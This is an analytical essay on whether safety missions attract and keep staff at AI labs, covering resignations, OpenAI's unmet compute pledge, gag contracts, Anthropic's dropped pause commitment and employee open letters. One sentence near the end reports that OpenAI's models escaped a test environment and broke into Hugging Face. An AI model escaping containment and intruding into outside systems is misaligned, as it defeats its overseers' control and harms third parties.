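As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, Amodei began to worry that new staff were coming for the money and not the mission, a source told Axios. According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), the company has reportedly started asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy.

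This question is a poor test of sincerity. Someone who cares only about money can give the expected answer as easily as someone who cares about safety, and candidates can prepare for the question now that the press has reported it. Some applicants already pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. In Spence's terms, a better test would cost an insincere candidate more than a sincere one. For example, Anthropic could offer recruits lower pay or fewer shares and see who still wanted to join, but it would also lose some excellent engineers to rivals.

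SignalFire mentions a 95% acceptance rate for Anthropic's job offers in the summary of a 2026 article, but this doesn't show whether the company's focus on safety attracts recruits. People who get through a long hiring process mostly want the job, and the rate would be just as high if they all wanted it for the shares.

The change in who applies also limits what we can learn from the older figures. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of the year Pasricha described. Even if all of them had stayed, they would be less than 2% of its staff today. SignalFire's 80% figure covers people who joined an obscure company run by worried researchers. Most current employees joined after it became famous and very valuable, and there is no particular reason to expect them to behave the same way.

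### Coverage after February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions. If its reputation for safety was keeping people there, more of them should have left afterwards, or fewer should have joined. The published statistics can't show whether this happened, because SignalFire's retention rates for individual labs stop in 2024 and Zeki's ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025. SignalFire's June 2026 report didn't update the lab rates.

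Only Zeki's DeepMind figures extend past February. In those figures, Anthropic was the most common destination for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Jumper and two of his AlphaFold colleagues moved there in the summer, so the new policy didn't put everyone off. But the yearly figure combines the months before and after the change, so it could hide a fall in Anthropic's share of these recruits in the spring. It also covers only people leaving DeepMind, who may never have cared much about Anthropic's promises.

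The third quarter of 2026 would be especially useful to study because, as Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' then. Anthropic's recruitment should have started to suffer that summer if engineers mainly follow the best product, or in the spring if they mainly follow its reputation for safety.

Departures after the stock market listing will be harder to interpret. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. Many employees will be able to sell a much larger part of their holdings after the 2026 earnings report. Someone who resigns then may have stayed only for the shares, or may have objected to the company's direction for months but been unable to afford to leave sooner.

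## Changed commitments and the resignations that followed

Hiring data can show that people left a lab, but not why. Several well-known former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given their reasons in resignation letters, interviews and court papers. If staff join for the mission and leave when it changes, as the shared-mission model predicts, most of them should complain about changed or broken commitments. Some do, but others complain about dishonest bosses or rules on what they could publish, and one left shortly before the policy change that might seem to explain his departure.

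### OpenAI's capped-profit company and the founding of Anthropic

In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders moved most of the staff from the nonprofit into a new "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) explained that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came before their own financial interests.

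In 2015, OpenAI's founders hoped that its goal and structure would matter most to the best researchers. Just over three years later, they had decided to offer shares as well. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff, and it wanted to "attract employees with startup-like equity". The founders knew their own recruiting better than anyone, so the decision is decent evidence that the mission alone wasn't bringing in as many people as they wanted.

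The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the new company led Anthropic's founders to leave. Dario Amodei stayed for about 21 months after the announcement, and in that time he asked for and got a promotion to vice president of research. The fullest account of the split is a Wall Street Journal history, republished by To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. It does describe a serious dispute about who should control AI. In 2017 Greg Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Because the buyers would include Russia and China, Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

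Most of the other quarrels were about power and credit. After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever weren't in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, and was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and the siblings shouted at him. When Altman later asked Dario to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

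In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo that framed the disagreement more as a matter of principle. He contrasted "market companies" such as OpenAI, which hoped to improve the world by selling products, with a "public-good company", which would study AI's dangers and deal with them. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He and Daniela Amodei then left with nearly a dozen colleagues.

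Amodei's public explanation for leaving OpenAI has changed. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who trusted each other and believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but would also need alignment, meaning work to give them the right values. In CEO Interviews' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), a transcript of a Bloomberg interview, he said that the two sides had disagreed about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he could no longer trust the people in charge. The Decoder similarly reported that Amodei had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and he no longer believed their motives were sincere. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's book, added that the Amodei siblings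 had privately described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

The later version isn't necessarily more honest, because by 2026 Amodei ran a company whose staff called it the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which gave him a commercial reason to question Altman's character. But the personal and safety explanations overlap, since someone who thinks his boss is dishonest has a good reason not to trust that boss with a dangerous technology.

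The personal explanation still weakens the split as evidence of concern about safety. Giving up a senior job at a leading lab is a big sacrifice, and Anthropic has recruited ever since on the story that its founders made it for safety. But leaving is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who can't stand their colleagues, so a person with only an ordinary interest in safety might have left too.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

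OpenAI made its most specific safety commitment in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised that, over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem. It also used the announcement to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" Leike vouched for the pledge, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

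Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team's quarterly budget never came close to that share, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips, according to six people familiar with its work. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

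The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The total was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it wouldn't grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team received an equal portion in each of the four years, its share of the company's capacity would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A reader who expected OpenAI to spend a fifth of its resources on safety could have been wrong even if the company had kept its word.

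On the most generous reading of its promise, OpenAI still had three years left to deliver when it disbanded the team in May 2024, so it is hard to say exactly when it broke that promise. A clearer promise, such as a fixed number of chips each quarter, would have given the team something to cite when managers turned down its requests.

Sutskever announced his departure that month and Leike followed within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He had recommended the pledge under his own name ten months earlier, so his criticism probably did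 more damage than an outsider's would have.

Altman and Brockman thanked him and set out an approach with more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less theoretical work on future ones. Many sensible researchers might agree with that approach, but it wasn't what OpenAI had offered the people it recruited in 2023.

Kahn's sources disagreed about whether priorities had changed. Five said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which led to Sutskever losing his influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If that person is right, the team found out that safety had never been a very high priority, rather than seeing it lose priority in 2024.

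Sutskever hinted at none of this in his farewell, where he predicted that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Yet in 2023, according to the same Fortune article that described the Amodeis' complaints, he had said that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". He may have changed his mind or wanted to leave politely. His farewell deserved very little weight as an informed endorsement.

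Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had already quit in April, telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than coordinating their departures.

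Losing 14 of 30 people in eight months is a lot. LinkedIn data implies that OpenAI as a whole was losing about 18% of its recruits a year, and at that rate a group of 30 would lose about four people in the same period. The count depends on Kokotajlo, who had become a critic and had to judge who counted as a safety researcher, but it would have to be very wrong for the difference to disappear. He also acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Some members of the disbanded team had moved to other parts of OpenAI where they could do similar work, and he still had friends there.

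Goldman also mentioned prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought the safety community exaggerated the danger to humanity. People who agreed with them might have thought better of OpenAI after the departures. OpenAI's reputation probably suffered mostly among people who already feared AI, whom it had been trying to recruit in 2023.

### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

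Very few people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had criticised it in public. That month, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that one reason was an exit agreement that barred former employees for life from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company began to change its paperwork. But Vox then obtained separation documents that executives had signed. The blogger Lakhani quotes from a letter in which the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had also signed similar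 documents. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the threat, because executives sign many things without reading them closely, but they make it harder to blame a junior lawyer.

Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, the year OpenAI created its capped-profit company so it could offer staff shares. The shares helped OpenAI hire people and later gave it a way to stop them from speaking out when they left.

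Such contracts make a former employee's silence very weak evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful, and that 10% of the people who leave a careful lab would criticise it if free to do so, compared with 60% of those who leave a careless one. If a former employee is free to speak and doesn't criticise the lab, the outsider should raise the estimate to 69%. If contracts silence nine out of ten critics, the outsider should raise it only to 51%.

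Kokotajlo refused to sign, and his criticism is more credible because he put his shares at risk to speak freely. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, another former researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his part in the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had first-hand knowledge of the matter, but he also had an interest in it because he worked for Anthropic by then.

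Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. In 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, and had spent the last of them advising its executives and board on how ready they were for AGI. News coverage grouped him with Leike and Kokotajlo, but his own account is much milder. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and couldn't say which was most important. He wanted to publish on more topics than OpenAI's review process allowed, and to be less biased and be seen that way. He also felt that he had already told the company most of what he had to say.

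Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and added that OpenAI's leaders would hardly dispute this. He still recommended working at OpenAI in most cases, particularly on safety and security. He left partly to gain credibility, because he had noticed that people dismiss warnings about fast progress as hype when they come from inside the industry.

The limits on publishing caused resentment at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman once rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper, the CSET study of costly signals, had praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot.

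Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, broke up when he left. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, the others joined various teams, and a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam took over some projects. Rosie Campbell, a colleague who worked on testing for dangerous abilities, resigned soon afterwards because she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, and had by then closed three teams named for concerns about the direction of AI in less than two years.

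Each time, the company moved most of the people to other teams, where good safety work may have continued. Spreading specialists around could even improve the products they work on. But while outsiders can find out whether a named team with a well-known leader still exists, they can't easily tell how much time its former members now spend on safety.

The largest formal change came on 28 October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but held 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. During the negotiations, the campaign group Not For Private Gain had pointed out that the 2019 arrangement put the duty to the Charter ahead of any duty to make a profit, and that OpenAI had not said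 whether the new company's directors would have the same duty.

Markov had a low opinion of Altman but thought the final result was better than he had expected. The nonprofit's directors still had a legal duty to the mission, which gave the state attorneys general a way to intervene. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chaired OpenAI's safety committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board, so he had no duty to the company's shareholders.

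The best-known objections from OpenAI researchers came from people who had already left. Markov's declaration supported a court brief that he and eleven other former employees filed in April 2025, in Musk's lawsuit over the company's nonprofit mission. If the people who care most about a lab's original aims leave over early changes, few will remain to resign over a bigger one, so a quiet workforce in 2025 is poor evidence that the restructuring was harmless.

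### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic largely avoided this kind of rebuke until 2026. In February it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which removed the commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) described that commitment as a pledge to halt work on models whose risks the company couldn't control. Co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change to Time magazine, arguing that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei admitted the same month that the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

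Kaplan makes a serious argument that if only the most careful lab stops, the less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and already had competitors. A defender could reply that Anthropic had expected more companies and governments to adopt similar rules. That may be a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't help someone who took a job on the understanding that the company would stop if it had to.

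Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left on 9 February, before the company announced the new policy. His *Why I Left Anthropic* doesn't mention pauses. He thanked his colleagues for their kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, and felt he had achieved what he came to do. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company. He planned to write, and perhaps to study poetry.

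Sharma's resignation should not be reduced to either a protest or a simple change of career. A footnote mentions two internal documents, one of them about accountability for the safety mission, in which he described the pressure to set aside what mattered most. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. Those documents probably contain the most informative part of his testimony.

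### Coxon, Zarkesh and control of the company

Jacob Coxon was much harsher when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post in full. In it, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be careful.

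Coxon objected to the race itself, which he thought a private company had no business starting. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect from competition. He had joined earlier in 2026, the year Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company's reputation was evidently still attracting people like him when it had dropped, or was about to drop, at least one of the policies behind that reputation.

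Some suspected a publicity stunt ahead of the stock market listing, since warnings about AI's power can make a company look impressive. State of AI argued this was unlikely, because no bank preparing a huge share sale would want such a headline. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Few of those people could have named an earlier change to Anthropic's safety policy.

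Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with his departing colleague and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

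Hubinger's support was partial. He also wrote, as Stanciuc reported, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", and he thought the risk from current models was low. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether working at Anthropic reduced or increased it.

Two months later the company listed its shares, and the co-founders kept control with 50.1% of the votes. New investors can't outvote them to stop them delaying a profitable model or to make them keep a safety promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't make them keep one either if the founders and employees combine to overrule it. An employee who disagrees with the founders can do little except try to persuade them, criticize them publicly or resign.

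Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and went on to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. About three months later, a week after the listing, he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which gives the most detailed account of how someone at Anthropic lost faith in its strategy.

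Zarkesh said Anthropic's position changed in small steps. At first the company wasn't sure it should do research on making AI more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually decided it was good to push towards AI that improves itself. He said competition had led Anthropic to abandon two safety policies: the commitment to pause, and a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of how a business customer uses its models.

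Zarkesh thought altruism had made these steps easier. If Anthropic is the lab most likely to do good, then keeping it ahead is good, and almost any compromise that does so can look justified. This also gives its staff a reason to think badly of rivals, because the case for racing is weaker if OpenAI might be trustworthy. Ben Thompson had made a similar criticism as an outsider, but Zarkesh was describing his own reasoning as well as his colleagues'.

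Zarkesh believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and in the letter he also credited Anthropic with sacrifices it had made on its own. The company had invited outside evaluators to work inside it, delayed its next big training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These look like much better signals than a statement of values, since each takes time or staff that a racing company would want. They don't fit a simple account in which Anthropic abandoned safety in February.

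### Where the leavers went

A resignation can damage one lab's reputation and improve another's. The eight cases below had quite different results.

| Person | Left | Reason given in public | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, late 2020 | Distrust of its leaders and disagreements about safety | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust in its leaders | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
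| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | No criticism of OpenAI | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products took priority over safety | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Nonprofit work on AI policy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on values, and a wish for different work | Took a break, planning to write |
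| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, August 2026 | Doubts about Anthropic's effect on the world | Talked to people across the industry, then published his letter |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to build self-improving AI | Left the industry |

Leike criticised OpenAI, and his move to Anthropic was an implicit recommendation of that company. Markov and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic, although Schulman stayed only about six months. Researchers who wanted to work on alignment and had lost confidence in OpenAI could see where some of its most respected people had gone. OpenAI's broken promise probably helped Anthropic's recruitment more than anything Anthropic could have published about itself.

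None of the three people who left Anthropic in 2026 announced a move to another leading lab. They had no obvious place to go, since Anthropic was already where worried researchers went when they gave up on the other labs. Coxon had made that move himself. When he left Anthropic too, he told the public to distrust both Anthropic and the lab he had left earlier, so neither could expect to gain recruits from the other's embarrassment.

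Zarkesh is a partial exception. Although safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI for years, he praised the company for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text that labs normally keep secret. He called this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same, and he hoped it would help the labs agree on a slower pace. He acknowledged that the measure is a very rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may have picked it because it suited the company. A lab with a poor reputation can evidently regain some trust by making a sacrifice that specialists recognise, even if most of the public has never heard of perplexity.

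Kokotajlo and Brundage left OpenAI to work outside the AI labs. That gave them more credibility with people who distrust the industry, but they gave up access to unreleased models and internal arguments. Their knowledge of OpenAI becomes more dated each year, and officials who consult them have to allow for that.

### Silent leavers and the people who stayed

At an attrition rate of 7% a year, the lower of the two rates estimated from the hiring data, about 370 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would leave each year. Only a handful of those who left published serious criticism in 2026. The rest may have left for family reasons, for more money or because they were tired, and some may have agreed with everything Coxon wrote. Journalists can quote only the letters that people publish, so the public record makes departures look more principled than they probably were on average.

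It could also make them look less principled. Kahn's sources spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and people who expect to work in the same small industry have reasons to leave politely even when no contract requires it. Sutskever's farewell would have counted as a vote of confidence if nobody had reported what he had said earlier.

The letters were written with hindsight. Zarkesh developed much of his conviction after he left, during hundreds of conversations with safety researchers, journalists and employees of other labs. Those conversations may have freed him from Anthropic's way of thinking, as he believes, or led him to adopt someone else's. His letter therefore reflects his views in November better than his views when he quit. People who have given up a good job also have a motive to conclude that they were right to leave.

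The same problem affects people who stay. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and the incentives inside a company shape what its employees consider reasonable, so it was no surprise that each company decided it should win the race. He was talking about OpenAI in 2024. Two years later Zarkesh described almost the same thing at Anthropic, and admitted that he hadn't recognised his own motivated reasoning until he left. Most of their colleagues are still there, and many have thought about the danger as carefully as Hubinger has.

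## Open letters and petitions by lab employees

Open letters show what a group of staff will say together, which individual resignations can't. But a signature is weak evidence of someone's convictions if signing was safe and everyone else was doing it. Some employees have anonymously asked for things their employer opposed, while others have joined their chief executive in calling for something the company already supported.

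### The letter to bring back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors included Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who had both worked on the dangers of AI. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within days. If the staff had joined mainly to make AI safe, we would expect many of them to have waited to hear the board's reasons before threatening to leave.

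Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories accused the directors of jeopardising OpenAI's mission, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted their view that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Many may have feared that Sam Altman's dismissal would destroy the one organisation they trusted to build AGI. But they were threatening to build it at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no charter putting humanity first. People who valued nonprofit control very highly would probably have made a different threat.

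Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation for the signatures, but it can't explain Sutskever's. He had helped remove Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return and said he would do everything he could to reunite the company. Money also mattered, because employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors, and the company's collapse would have put that sale in serious trouble. Employees would have signed whether they cared only about the sale or cared only about the mission and thought the board had botched things.

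Peer pressure probably added names as the day went on. Early reports on Monday counted about 500 signatures, so the last 250 people knew that most of their colleagues had already signed. Anyone who refused would have been easy to identify and might have ended up with shares in a company with almost no staff. Signing had also become much less risky, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) credited the threat of a brain drain with ending the crisis. Nadella's guarantee made that threat believable, but it also made each signature weaker evidence of conviction.

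The board made the choice easier still by telling the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reports that Sutskever had secretly sent fellow directors about seventy pages of memos and evidence. In the memos, he alleged that Altman had misled executives and board members, including about safety protocols. Most employees presumably knew nothing about the memos when they signed the letter backing Altman, so it doesn't show that they would have forgiven deception about safety.

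Some safety researchers must have signed as well. Kokotajlo counted about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI around that time, so even if all 23 people who didn't sign were in that group, about seven of its members signed. A lab that hires safety-minded people therefore can't assume they will side with safety-minded directors in a crisis, particularly if the directors don't tell them what it is about.

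### Warnings from anonymous employees

Seven months later, OpenAI's staff were far more reluctant to sign something. In June 2024, just after the press exposed the exit agreements that silenced former employees, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use contracts, or threats to people's shares, to stop criticism about risks.
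- They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stayed secret.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Only 13 people signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and 11 of them were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, who made up at most about 0.5% of its staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who gave a name. Fear of retaliation probably explains the low number better than a lack of concern, since the letter asked AI companies not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about risk. Three eminent computer scientists,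 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter's principles, but none of them depended on a lab for a salary.

Hilton and colleagues pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. Breaking a voluntary promise is often legal, so an employee who reveals that a lab has done so may have no protection. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes that staff will enforce such promises. The signatories also doubted that special governance structures could overcome the companies' financial incentives. OpenAI had begun to change its exit paperwork before the letter appeared, so it is hard to tell what the letter achieved.

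In September 2024 a larger group supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models and protect whistleblowers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, who were current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Signing was riskier for current employees of OpenAI, which opposed the bill, than for those of Anthropic, which had called it good on balance. Former OpenAI employees had already criticised Altman for asking for regulation and then fighting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

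### Former staff against OpenAI's restructuring

Twelve former OpenAI employees gave unusually direct evidence about recruitment when they tried to support Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. According to The Decoder, they considered the nonprofit structure essential for attracting safety-focused staff. If they were right, OpenAI had benefited from the reputation its founding promises gave it, and was now giving up the structure that had helped it hire them.

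The twelve were recalling their motives years later, though, to support one side in a lawsuit, and they are a small, self-selected group. OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2019 that they needed to offer shares as well. The judge refused to accept the brief because its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions at that stage.

Former employees got more of what they wanted outside the courtroom. That same month, some of them asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from moving control of its technology to a for-profit business (AP News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, 2025). In a letter organised by Not For Private Gain, they argued that the plan would violate a duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. They also objected, Fortune noted, that the attorneys general would lose much of their power to protect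 the public. When OpenAI restructured in October, the nonprofit kept control. Nobody can say how much the letter contributed, because the attorneys general had their own lawyers and Musk was still suing.

### Google DeepMind and military work

DeepMind's staff have mostly petitioned about military uses of AI. According to TIME, nearly 200 of them asked Google in May 2024 to drop its contracts with military organisations, which they said broke the company's AI rules. DeepMind had pledged never to work on military technology, but Google's cloud business was selling its AI to governments and their armed forces. TechSpot reported that the signatories were about 5% of DeepMind's staff and that executives still hadn't addressed their concerns months later. In February 2025 Google quietly removed from its public website a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks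 international norms.

Google had made that commitment because of an earlier protest. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google eventually abandoned the contract. The commitment lasted about seven years, but the staff couldn't stop Google from withdrawing it.

Google employees petitioned again in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), hundreds of AI researchers urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Google agreed to the deal within days. The number of signatures later reached about 1,000, well under 1% of Google's workforce.

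The kind of protest that worked in 2018 failed in 2026. One person told Fortune (2026) that Google had learned from Maven and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Current and former employees also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting. That explanation is a little surprising for AI researchers, whom every lab was trying to hire. But their scarcity gives them leverage only if managers expect them to leave or stop working, and signing a petition doesn't by itself signal either.

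Some DeepMind staff in Britain seem to have drawn the same conclusion. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes their attempt to form the first union at a leading AI lab, which would represent about 1,000 people in London. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. The union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid, but DeepMind's wider staff hadn't voted. One researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always meant making controversial projects so much trouble that "they are not worth it".

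### Rival labs' employees support Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI supported it with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to hold to the same limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of all signatories giving their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later counted nearly 1,000. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for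 Anthropic's position.

These employees knew the industry well and owned shares in Anthropic's competitors, so they had no obvious financial reason to praise it. Some also supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. Their endorsement is much better evidence than praise from Anthropic's own investors or employees. But they endorsed its limits on military use, not its precautions against losing control of AI. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A job candidate who saw only the letter could easily have thought that the company was becoming stricter about everything.

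The signatories took a moderate risk. They criticised a deal their employers wanted and sided with a company in a fight with the US government, but they did not have to reveal confidential information. Very few OpenAI employees signed early on. The 50 to 60 who had signed when Engadget counted would have been about 1% of OpenAI's staff, even if the company had only half as many employees as it did that July. OpenAI and Google both later signed deals with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work.

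### A letter the companies liked

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the biggest letter of the year and one of the safest to sign. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down now.

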